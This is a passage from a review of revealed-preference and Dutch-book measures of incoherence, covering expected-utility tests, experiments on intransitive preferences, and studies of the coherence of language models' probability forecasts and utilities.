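Within each choice, the ratio between any two εs must lie between 1/(1 + e) and 1 + e. The measure is the smallest e for which the data fit. Grace's two price ratios can each move towards the other by a factor of 1 + e, so we need (1 + e)² ≥ 2, and the smallest e is about 0.41. In general, the limit on a product rises from 1 to (1 + e)^m, where m is the number of amounts left in the numerator after cancelling any that also appear in the denominator. If we take logarithms, finding the smallest e becomes a linear program.

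There are three ways to interpret Grace's 0.41:

- She misperceived the prices. Both times she acted as if a tails dollar cost 2.83 times as much as a heads dollar, when the true ratios were 2 and 4.
- Her beliefs changed. She acted as if heads had a 58.6% chance in the first choice and a 41.4% chance in the second.
- Her tastes changed. Money after heads was worth 41% more to her than money after tails in the first choice, and the reverse in the second.

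Altering beliefs, marginal utilities or prices gives the same number because the same ε can multiply the probability, multiply the marginal utility, or move to the other side of the equation and divide the price. Only the ratios between the εs matter, so we can rescale the altered beliefs to sum to 1. Moving ε to the other side inverts these ratios, but the permitted range stays the same when inverted.

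The value of e therefore doesn't identify which kind of error someone made, and the errors need not follow any pattern. Rank-dependent utility can also be seen as letting beliefs vary, but it requires them to depend on how the outcomes rank. Here, beliefs can change arbitrarily from one choice to the next.

### Three large experiments

Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to the Dutch panel of Choi and colleagues and to two American samples, one from Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) and one from Carvalho and Silverman (2019). The American subjects also divided points between two equally likely accounts on 25 budgets.

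| Sample | Subjects | Efficiency index of 1 | Mean e | Median e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 1,182 | 23% | 3.03 | 2.73 |
| American, 2016 | 1,119 | 19% | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| American, 2019 | 1,423 | 22% | 2.49 | 2.08 |

About a fifth of the subjects made choices that fit some utility function exactly, but only five of the 3,724 fit risk-averse expected utility exactly. The typical departure was also large. Mistaken beliefs could explain the median Dutch subject's choices only if, in at least one choice, the subject treated even odds as 3.73 to 1, a 79% chance for one of the accounts.

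The efficiency index predicts e poorly. The correlation between them was −0.18 in the Dutch sample, −0.12 in the 2016 American sample and −0.35 in the 2019 American sample. Among people with an efficiency index of 1, e varied as much as in the whole sample.

Dominated choices explain much of the difference. On average, subjects put more points in the more expensive account in six to nine of their 25 choices. Subjects who often did this tended to have a high e, but not necessarily a low efficiency index. For example, if blue points cost up to four times as much as red ones, someone who always picks the blue account has an efficiency index of 1 but an e of 3.

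Simulations also suggest that dominated choices affect e the most. Real subjects had a lower e than simulated subjects who chose completely at random, but a much higher e than simulated subjects who chose at random among undominated options. So a low e is weak evidence that someone carefully maximizes expected utility, since avoiding dominated options can be enough to produce one.

Echenique and colleagues found that people far from expected utility by their measure had much higher estimated risk aversion than people close to it. They found no such relationship for the efficiency index. Economists who screen subjects by that index therefore keep many people whose risk aversion is estimated with a model that doesn't fit them.

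In all three samples, people aged 16 to 34 were closer to expected utility than people aged 65 or over, and people with jobs were closer than people without. These differences may partly overlap, since older people are less likely to work. People who did better on tests of cognitive ability also had a lower e. Education made a significant difference only in the Dutch sample, and sex and income only in the 2019 American one. Although income made no significant difference to e in the Dutch sample, richer people there had a higher efficiency index.

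Echenique and colleagues also test whether each subject could be an expected-utility maximizer who misperceives prices. The test requires an assumption about the size of the misperceptions. Across the assumptions they tried, it rejected the hypothesis for at most 30% of the Dutch subjects, 11% of the 2016 American sample and 21% of the 2019 one. When they assumed larger misperceptions, it rejected the hypothesis for almost nobody. The low rejection rates therefore reflect how much error the test allows more than whether people maximize expected utility.

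### The lattice method

Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, test expected utility without assuming risk aversion. They take every amount in the data, plus zero, and form a grid, or lattice, from all the possible combinations. For Grace, the amounts are $0, $10, $15, $25 and $30. Her choices fit expected utility if and only if we can assign higher utilities to larger amounts so that each bundle she chose has an expected utility at least as high as that of every affordable bundle on the grid, and higher than that of any that cost less.

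In her second choice, Grace could have afforded her first bundle with tokens to spare, so we need u(25) + u(15) > u(30) + u(10). In her first choice, she could have bought $15 of each, so we need u(30) + u(10) > 2u(15). Utilities of 0, 10, 15, 25 and 29 satisfy both conditions and also make the other affordable bundles on the grid worse than the ones she chose. Grace therefore fits expected utility exactly, although e is 0.41.

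However, Grace can't be risk averse at every amount. One utility function that fits her choices has a slope of 1 up to $13.75, 2 from there to $15, 1 again up to $25, 0.5 up to $30 and 0.25 above that. An extra dollar is worth twice as much just below $15 as just above it. Two choices are weak evidence for this rise in slope, so requiring risk aversion seems reasonable here. It also seems reasonable for the experiments, because a risk lover would put everything in one account and about 76% of subjects never did.

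If the choices don't fit expected utility, the lattice method shrinks the budgets until they do, which gives an efficiency index. The method can also require risk aversion. With that requirement, cutting Grace's first budget by 5% is enough to make the choices fit, for example with a utility function whose slope is 1 up to $25 and 0.25 above it. So Grace's choices imply large errors about prices but waste little money.

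### Where the measures disagree

Small mistakes at extreme prices raise e the most. Suppose someone wants equal amounts in both accounts but accidentally puts $10.01 in the more expensive one and $10 in the other. If the more expensive account costs five times as much, e must be at least 4.

This happened in the experiments because subjects chose by clicking on a line and could rarely hit the exact midpoint. For one American subject, who split the points almost equally every time, the lattice index was 1 to three decimal places, with or without risk aversion, but e was 4.39. In an earlier draft, between 6% and 12% of each sample made nearly equal splits on all 25 budgets, and the subject with the highest e in each experiment was in this group. Other kinds of choices produced the same disagreement, so imprecise clicking doesn't fully explain it.

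Echenique and colleagues defend the high score on the grounds that they chose their sources of error in advance, and that a model allowing for any error would make expected utility untestable. That is a fair reason not to redefine e after seeing the data. But the lattice index is more useful for predicting what this subject will do, because the prediction that the subject will split the points equally is very accurate.

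The two measures disagree in the opposite direction when someone makes large mistakes at nearly equal prices. Suppose someone puts all their money in an account that costs 1.5 times as much as the other. This requires an e of only 0.5, but the same lottery was available for two thirds of the money, so the lattice index is at most 0.67. Two American subjects had lattice indices of 0.70 and 0.66, below the sample median of 0.73, but their e values of 0.62 and 0.78 were far better than the median of 2.53. Both usually bought less of an account when its price rose and made only a few dominated choices.

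The size of the error needed to explain a choice depends on whether the error is in the value of an option or in prices or beliefs. Chambers and Echenique cite a 2024 paper in which McGranaghan and colleagues argue that a fairly small shock added to expected utility can explain many of the best-known violations of the theory. If someone chooses an option worth one cent less than the alternative, a tiny shock to the value of a whole option can explain the mistake, but an error in prices or beliefs has to be large to do so.

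### Relaxed first-order conditions

*Relaxed Optimization* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2023), which Echenique and colleagues describe as independent work from the same period, develops an equivalent measure. It allows first-order conditions to hold approximately and measures the gap between prices and marginal utilities. For risk-averse expected utility, its index equals e/(1 + e), so it ranks people in the same order as e does. Grace's e of 0.41 becomes 0.29, and the median Dutch e of 2.73 becomes 0.73.

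Echenique and colleagues characterize the data that lie within a given e of expected utility, while de Clippel and Rozen give axioms for comparing the gaps between prices and marginal utilities. De Clippel and Rozen's index can also measure the fit of other classes of utility function, and it works wherever first-order conditions make sense, including on the curved or kinked budgets that result from progressive taxation.

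### Dependence on the budgets and the worst choice

The budgets set an upper limit on e. If the perturbed prices of two equally likely accounts were always equal, a risk-neutral person would find every way of spending the budget equally good, so any choices would fit. In the experiments, 1 + e therefore can't exceed the largest ratio between the two prices on any budget. In the earlier draft, about 13% of subjects were at this limit. An experiment with more extreme prices could have given them a higher e, so the averages from different experiments aren't directly comparable.

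A single choice can also determine a person's e. Everyone in the 2016 American sample faced the same budgets, and 172 of them had an e of exactly 3.5925, which came from one budget where one account cost 4.5925 times as much as the other. To check whether such choices drive their findings, Echenique and colleagues dropped each person's worst one or two choices, and also tried averaging the perturbations instead of taking the largest. The relationships between e and both the efficiency index and demographics stayed broadly the same. This supports the comparisons between groups, but an individual's e may reflect one careless choice.

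Another choice can raise e but never lower it. Grace's e was zero after her first choice and rose to 0.41 after her second. The theorems of Chambers and Echenique bound the gap from expected utility for every lottery, because they assume that an axiom nearly holds everywhere. A small e on 25 budgets describes only those 25 choices, so it doesn't limit how badly expected utility might predict the 26th.

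## Telling intransitive preferences from random error

The shopper who picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple may have a fixed ranking and have made one careless choice. If so, asking her again will usually break the cycle, and a score for her incoherence measures her carelessness. But she may really prefer each fruit to the next, in which case she will keep giving the same three answers. Indices for budget data usually can't distinguish these cases, because each budget comes up only once. An experimenter has to ask the same questions repeatedly to tell them apart.

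### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce real cycles with five gambles:

| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
| Expected value | $1.46 | $1.58 | $1.69 | $1.77 | $1.83 |

The students saw each chance of winning only as a sector of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was easy to ignore. Tversky expected some of them to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, but between distant ones by the chance of winning. Such a person prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

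He invited 18 Harvard students to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose answers suggested this pattern. Over the next five weeks, each chose between every pair 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

Tversky tested these choices for weak stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it, five of them significantly by his test. When he explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

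### When a person's ranking varies

Weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test for someone whose ranking changes from day to day. Suppose a person ranks options a, b and c in the order abc, bca or cab, each on a third of days. She chooses a over b when her ranking is abc or cab, b over c when it is abc or bca, and c over a when it is bca or cab. She makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time, so her majority choices form a cycle even though her ranking is transitive every day.

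Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a professor who teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearest of three meeting places. In their mixture model, the person has some ranking at every moment, and P(x, y), the probability of choosing x over y, is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y.

No ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a. Each ranking satisfies at most two of these conditions, so

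P(a, b) + P(b, c) + P(c, a) ≤ 2

If the person must always choose one of the two options, P(c, a) is 1 − P(a, c), and we can rewrite this as the triangle inequality:

P(a, b) + P(b, c) − P(a, c) ≤ 1

The professor's choices just satisfy the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. With up to five options, a set of choice probabilities fits some mixture of rankings if and only if it satisfies every triangle inequality.

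Now suppose someone chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% and a over c 70%. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1. If this person never makes errors, the excess over 1 is a lower bound on how often her preferences are cyclic, here 10% of the time.

### Few violations in Illinois

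Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Six of the eight students violated at least one triangle inequality, but only one student's violation was statistically significant. Iverson and Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under the correct statistical test.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening them first. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in each of three sets of five gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, another had cash gambles with equal expected values, and the third offered prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Unrelated gambles separated these choices to make earlier answers harder to remember.

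Only two of the 54 tests showed a significant violation at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. But both came from the same student, who clearly failed the test with each set of cash gambles, so the student's preferences may really have been cyclic.

Counting cycles, as many researchers do instead, is a poor measure because someone who flips a coin for every choice produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples yet satisfies the triangle inequality. In the Illinois experiment, such a person would have had about 50 cycles in each set of gambles. The student with the significant violations had 29 and 46, while some students whose choices fitted the mixture model had more than 50.

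The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how many preferences have to change to restore transitivity. Suppose someone prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, from 0 to 101, with a single exception. If she prefers 0 to 2, she has one cycle, and if she prefers 0 to 101, she has 100, but reversing that one preference restores transitivity in either case. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) criticizes another numerical index of intransitivity for not being based on any model of choice.

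### Birnbaum's objections

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for Tversky's cycles is weak, but objects to testing for them with choice proportions alone. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a in two thirds of the sessions, and has the reverse preferences in the rest. Her preferences are never transitive, yet her choice proportions are the same as the professor's, so the triangle inequality can't detect her cycles, however many times she answers. Finding them requires looking at which answers she gives in the same session.

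The statistical test also assumes that answers are independent and that the probabilities stay the same throughout. Birnbaum found that for 15 of the 18 Illinois students, rounds of choices close together in time were more alike than rounds far apart. If the assumptions held, only about half the students should have shown this tendency. The students' preferences may have changed gradually.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) dispute this evidence in *Reply*. They argue that Birnbaum's 2012 tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates and that the results don't replicate within participants. They also report that the Illinois data pass an established test of the same assumptions. That answers the statistical objection better than the objection to using proportions, which would remain even if every answer were independent. Regenwetter and colleagues had considered analysing whole patterns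 of answers, but concluded this would require larger experiments.

Tests of choice proportions can miss a repeated cycle in a person's answers. One Illinois student gave the same cyclic pattern of answers about four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds, yet the triangle inequalities showed no significant violation. If the student's preferences were transitive and the answers independent, the pattern would have at most a 32% chance of appearing in each round, and less than a 1% chance of appearing in 12 or more of the 20. However, there are five ways to pick four gambles from five, which gives more chances to find such a pattern by luck, so Birnbaum leaves open whether the cycle is real.

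### Estimating the error rate

Birnbaum prefers a true-and-error model, in which a person has fixed true preferences within a block of questions but sometimes gives the wrong answer. The true preferences may be transitive or cyclic. Each question has its own error rate e, which must be below one half, and errors are independent.

We can estimate e by asking the same question twice in a block. A person gives different answers if exactly one of them is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If 18% of people change their answer, e is therefore 0.1. If a share p of people truly prefer the safer of two gambles, the probability of choosing it both times is

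p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

Similar formulas for three questions let us estimate how many people have each of the eight possible patterns of true preferences.

A model of random error should allow error rates to differ between questions. When they do, errors alone can produce cycles that mostly run in one direction, even if nobody has cyclic preferences. Suppose everyone truly ranks three gambles in the order a, b, c, and the error rate is 5% for a against b and for b against c, but 40% for a against c. Then 36% of people will choose a over b, b over c and c over a, while only 0.15% will show the opposite cycle. These choices also violate the triangle inequality, since 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.6 = 1.3, which exceeds the limit of 1.

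This matters for the early evidence on regret theory, in which people anticipate regretting their choice and give disproportionate weight to large differences between what they get and what they could have had. Around 1990, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found more preference cycles in the direction regret theory predicts than in the opposite direction. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) note that such studies remain controversial because it is hard to tell true violations from random errors. The display may also have caused part of the effect, since people can give an outcome more weight when it appears as two separate events.

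Repeated answers are better evidence. In the example with unequal error rates, 13% of people would give the same cycle twice, but 29% would give the true ranking twice. If a person's true ranking is transitive, they are at least as likely to repeat it as to repeat a particular cycle, because each error rate is below one half. So if more people repeat a cycle than repeat all the transitive rankings combined, noise of this kind is unlikely to explain it.

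### The best evidence for real cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found such a case. They designed ten sets of three lotteries to produce cycles, plus one control set, and gave 100 students at the University of Warwick every pair twice. One set consisted of these lotteries:

- X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise.
- Y pays £10 for certain.
- Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise.

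If the lotteries are independent, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the likelier winner will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Most of the observed cycles went in the opposite direction. Over both rounds, 71.5% of choices favoured Y over X, 64.5% favoured Z over Y and 73% favoured X over Z.

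About 59% of the students' patterns for this set were cyclic. If the students had transitive rankings and made errors as the true-and-error model assumes, the expected share could be at most 50%, and only if they answered two of the questions without error and one at random. In addition, 26 students gave the same cycle in both rounds, while only about six repeated any transitive ranking. A small pilot had already identified this set as especially prone to cycles, so the result wasn't just the most extreme of eleven by chance.

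Across the ten sets, 26.5% of patterns were cyclic, barely more than the 25% that coin flips would produce. However, 32% of the patterns that students repeated were cyclic, and the more consistent half of the students had more cycles than the others. In the control set, only 6% of patterns were cyclic. When Butler and Pogrebna swapped the lowest prizes of X and Z in the set above and raised Z's top prize to £30, cyclic patterns fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. So the same people can have cyclic preferences over some lotteries and transitive preferences over very similar ones.

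They also asked students to pick their favourite of all three lotteries. If everyone always chose by a ranking, Y could be the favourite no more often than it beat Z in a direct choice, which happened 35.5% of the time. But students picked Y 48.5% of the time. Besides having cyclic preferences, people may value a lottery differently when another option is available.

In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) found convincing evidence of real cycles in three of the eleven sets. The model estimates that 51%, 34% and 38% of students truly had the cycle in these sets, and that the average over all eleven was 18%. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) tested gambles like Tversky's and estimated that only about 1% of people were truly intransitive.

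The 51% estimate, for the set with X, Y and Z above, is the least reliable of the three because the model fits that set badly. For example, eight students reversed all three answers between rounds, which independent errors should rarely cause. The model fits the sets behind the 34% and 38% estimates much better. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supports the original findings, and that the experiment hadn't assumed which way the cycles would run.

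According to Birnbaum, regret theory predicts cycles in the direction that these students showed. But in a 2015 experiment, Birnbaum and Diecidue found few such cycles, and they also found systematic violations of another condition that regret theory implies. The Warwick results are therefore better evidence that some people have cyclic preferences than that regret causes those preferences.

### Noise in the common-ratio choices

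Random error can also look like a violation of the independence axiom. In the Allais (common-ratio) choices, people tend to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but not a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000. McGranaghan and colleagues explain this pattern by adding a random shock to expected utility, and Chambers and Echenique note that Loomes made a similar point in 2005.

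Noise can have this effect because the chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first. For an expected-utility maximizer, the difference in value between the two options is therefore a quarter as large, while the shock may be just as big. Suppose the shocks are normally distributed, and someone who truly prefers the sure $3,000 chooses it 80% of the time. She will choose the 25% chance of $3,000 only 58% of the time. If the shocks are independent, she will show the common-ratio pattern 33% of the time and the opposite pattern only 12% of the time. An experimenter who compared these rates might wrongly conclude that she systematically violates independence.

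Noise of this kind weakens her second preference but doesn't reverse it. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, 80% of people chose the sure prize. If normal shocks of the same size affected both questions, at most about 45% could have chosen the 20% chance of $4,000, however much their tastes differed. But 65% did, so this simple kind of noise can't explain the whole effect.

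## How incoherent the probabilities and choices of language models are

People who answer the same question 20 times get tired and may remember their earlier answers. Language models avoid both problems because an experimenter can ask each question in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar used this method to look for Dutch books against 15 models, with 365,100 queries in all.

### A Dutch book test on stock returns

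Each query gives the model a stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and asks for the probability that the next day's return will fall in a given range. The four basic ranges are below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. They can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. A linear program then finds the bets that guarantee a gambler the largest profit when the absolute stakes sum to 1. This profit is the neutral/sum rate of incoherence, so it also equals the largest-change distance to coherence.

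Andrews and Sarkar sampled 100 stock-days from August to December 2025. The most coherent model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, released that August. The guaranteed profit from betting against it averaged 0.0021 per dollar staked, less than half of the 0.005 for Ann. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2 at 0.199, about twice the rate for the agent with credence 0.6 in both an event and its negation. In the earlier example, where the probabilities of two neighbouring ranges didn't add up to that of the combined range, the profit was 0.0111, about five times GPT-OSS-120B's average. The models' probabilities had four decimal places, so rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005.

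The other 13 models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, three versions of GPT-5.6 and five Claude models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Some date from 2025, and others were among the strongest available in summer 2026.

The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profits differed by a factor of nearly 100. Daily stock returns are hard to predict, so a good forecaster can do only slightly better than a mediocre one. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence and 32 in accuracy.

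### How the questions change the score

Andrews and Sarkar varied the questions only for GPT-OSS-120B, which they had picked because it seemed particularly coherent in early trials. Most of the changes they found therefore start from a very low level of incoherence.

The model was less coherent when asked about two stocks at once. The probability that stock A falls in its lowest range should equal the sum of four joint probabilities, one for each range of stock B. Adding the 16 joint events raised the average profit by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower this profit, so a second comparison used only sets of eight events. Sets that contained all four parts of such a sum gave a profit 0.0010 higher than sets that did not. For events on two different days, the difference was 0.0021.

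Asking about all 14 events in one query reduced the profit almost to the level of rounding error. Asking about an event and its negation together also helped, but pairing loosely related events made the incoherence worse. The model can evidently give coherent answers when it sees the questions together, but most users don't ask for forecasts this way.

Irrelevant remarks in the query increased the profit by up to an order of magnitude. The largest increases came from a note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" and a note that the user felt optimistic. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning had a significant effect. The gut-feeling note may have such a large effect because it appears in every session, where it could pull the probabilities of both an event and its negation towards 70%.

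Useful information didn't always make the model more coherent either. It became more coherent when told how often past returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when told to count them itself and then apply its judgment. Giving it the stock's name and a recent headline also increased the profit.

### Noise and lasting inconsistency

Averaging GPT-OSS-120B's answers over five attempts helped only a little, because 95% of its answers were the same every time. For other models, random variation matters more.

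Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates variation between wordings from inconsistency that persists. He tests the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

In one example, the model reads several sources' reports about whether a factory will close, along with their track records. The correct probability that one source is careful is 0.258. The factory has a 0.114 chance of closing if that source is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall probability of closing should therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asks for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compares the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the one its other answers imply.

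He measures the gap in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. For some questions he also uses three different wordings. If σ² is the variance between wordings, the average of three gaps still contains noise with variance σ²/3, which he subtracts to estimate the persistent part. The results for seven models, some newer than those of Andrews and Sarkar, are:

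| Model | Average gap | Noise between wordings | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it comes from a subset of the questions and gives large gaps more weight. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but asking again in other words would probably help more with GLM. These estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the persistent gap is 0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini.

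Whether noise in a model's answers should count as incoherence depends on the purpose of the measure. Someone who acts on a single set of answers can lose money through noise as easily as through lasting inconsistency. But noise is poor evidence that the model has incoherent beliefs.

### Whether the stated numbers are beliefs

A model's probability for a claim also depends on how one extracts it. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B about 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. When they used the model's probability of answering "yes", the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When they asked the model to write down a probability, the average difference was only 0.122. These differences are the guaranteed losses in dollars with a $1 stake on each statement and a $1 stake on its negation, so the losses per dollar staked are half as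 large.

They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and found an average miss of 0.064. This was about five times what variation between repeated requests would produce, so Jev isn't coherent either.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a violation shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the measurement does not reveal them, or both. They compared a model's confidence on two-step questions, such as where the director of a film was born, with its confidence after they supplied the answer to the first step. Supplying that answer makes the question easier, so confidence should not fall.

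The model's stated confidence violated this rule on only 4.9% of questions, while confidence measured by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed violated it on 31%. The stated confidence had fewer violations mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%, which leaves little room for them. With only 16 samples, some of the 31% must be due to chance.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that these numbers are beliefs. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, considers a model that predicts its training text perfectly. Suppose half the writers assert a claim and half deny it, and 80% of those who assert it write formally, while 80% of those who deny it write informally. The model will then give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. Both numbers are correct as predictions of the text, but if they are treated as betting prices,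 a gambler can buy a $1 bet on the claim at 20 cents and sell the same bet at 80 cents, making 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

Andrews and Sarkar therefore treat coherence as a property of the model's responses, whether or not those responses correspond to beliefs. This is enough for users, who act on the responses in either case.

A model's score on one set of events doesn't reliably carry over to another. Dragonevskiy tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on simple comparisons and facts. The median guaranteed profit per dollar staked was zero for claims about capital cities, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. The maximum for a claim and its negation is 0.5. In Potash's data, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average gap of at most 0.02 on source and fault-diagnosis problems that stated every number, and 0.80 on chains of claims that described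 the evidence only in words. Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that their ranking of models would hold with a different prompt or subject.

### Coherence and accuracy

In each of the studies, more coherent answers tended to be more accurate. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91. Some of the newer models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could have improved their accuracy.

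Part of this correlation follows from the theorem on projections. On average, making Mistral Small 3.2 coherent requires changing at least one of its 14 probabilities by about 0.2, so its squared distance from coherence is about 0.04 or more. Projection is guaranteed to reduce its total squared error by at least that much, or about 0.003 per forecast, which is noticeable when the best and worst models differ by only 0.019.

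In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found a weaker correlation among 2024 models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They checked ten rules separately instead of looking for the best bets across all the forecasts. Their gambler trades with a market maker based on the logarithmic score, so violations near 0 and 1 count for more. For example, credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in an event and its negation miss summing to 1 by 0.1, as do credences of 0.89 and 0.01, but the first pair scores 0.01 and the second scores 0.057.

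Combined across all ten rules, this measure had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions from news articles. The correlations were highest for the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), at 0.92 and 0.71, and much lower for the negation rule, at 0.60 and −0.36. How well coherence predicts accuracy therefore depends a lot on which rules are used.

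Potash also found a correlation within each model, from 0.40 to 0.62, between the error of the direct answer and the size of the gap between the direct and implied answers. If two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth, so a large gap is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the gap was large, Gemini's direct answers had larger errors on average than its implied answers, and the reverse was true for Claude Haiku.

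Making a model more coherent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting the answers to make them consistent. The model became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but its consistency on other rules and its accuracy did not reliably improve. The theorem guarantees a better total score for a group of related forecasts, but this method keeps only the adjusted answer to the original question, and the score for that answer can get worse.

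*Revealed Rationality* cites some evidence for an effect in the other direction. In a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues, training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also reduced its violations, although the training didn't target them.

### Training without outcome labels

Dutch books don't depend on what happens, so a developer could use them to train a model on questions that nobody can answer yet. *Revealed Rationality* proposes generating many artificial problems and penalizing the model for incoherent answers. The penalty for credences is the Dutch book's guaranteed profit, and the penalty for purchases is one minus Afriat's efficiency index. If a penalty reaches zero, some probability function or utility function explains all the answers, at least when the prices are random enough to avoid exact ties.

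For choices under risk, Echenique and colleagues' measure e is less suitable for training because it depends only on the order of the amounts chosen, so a small improvement in the model's choices may not change it. *Revealed Rationality* therefore shrinks the larger amount in each comparison until the violation disappears. Grace bought 30 heads dollars in one choice and 25 in the other, so reducing the 30 by one sixth removes the violation, and her penalty is 1/6.

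Penalizing incoherence could make a model coherent but still wrong. For example, a model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow would incur no penalty. *Revealed Rationality* acknowledges that the probabilities and utilities produced by this training could be terrible, and recommends the penalties only alongside other training.

Dragonevskiy's experiments show that this can happen in practice. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer factual questions, with a penalty for Dutch books involving negations or the same claim in two question formats. The median profit from Dutch books on negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.33 without the penalty. But in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on questions that required combining facts fell to chance. When training went wrong, the model could either give everything a probability of 0.5 or give extreme probabilities that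 were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth.

He then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth he knew. The median profit on negations was now 0.0015, and the model's accuracy on separate factual questions was 85%, compared with 83% for ordinary training. Eight of ten runs met his standard for stability. This version needs labels, but they don't account for all of the improvement, since the accuracy penalty alone failed to reduce the disagreement between question formats. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs still ended with only 51% accuracy. This is one author's work on small models, so it is unclear how larger models would respond.

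### Choices and fitted utilities

Early tests of language models' choices gave high scores for consistency. *Revealed Rationality* reports that GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency index above 0.997 on budget problems about risk, time, sharing and food, higher than people scored in similar experiments. But these problems had only two goods and relatively few budgets, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The scores also depend on the prompt. A 2025 study by Wen found that giving a model a role such as "economist" made it violate GARP substantially more often.

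In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between two outcomes at a time, on subjects from global politics to religion, and fitted a utility function to the answers. They concluded that models' values become more coherent as the models become more capable.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may not extend to new ones. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote six variants of each, three better and three worse. They had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other outcomes, ten times in each order. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never choose it less often.

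On average, 59.5% of these seven-step sequences had no dip, and individual models ranged from 10% to 80%. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. If a model always chooses the better version, the triangle inequality rules out any dip in its true choice probabilities, so unclear wording can't easily explain the dips.

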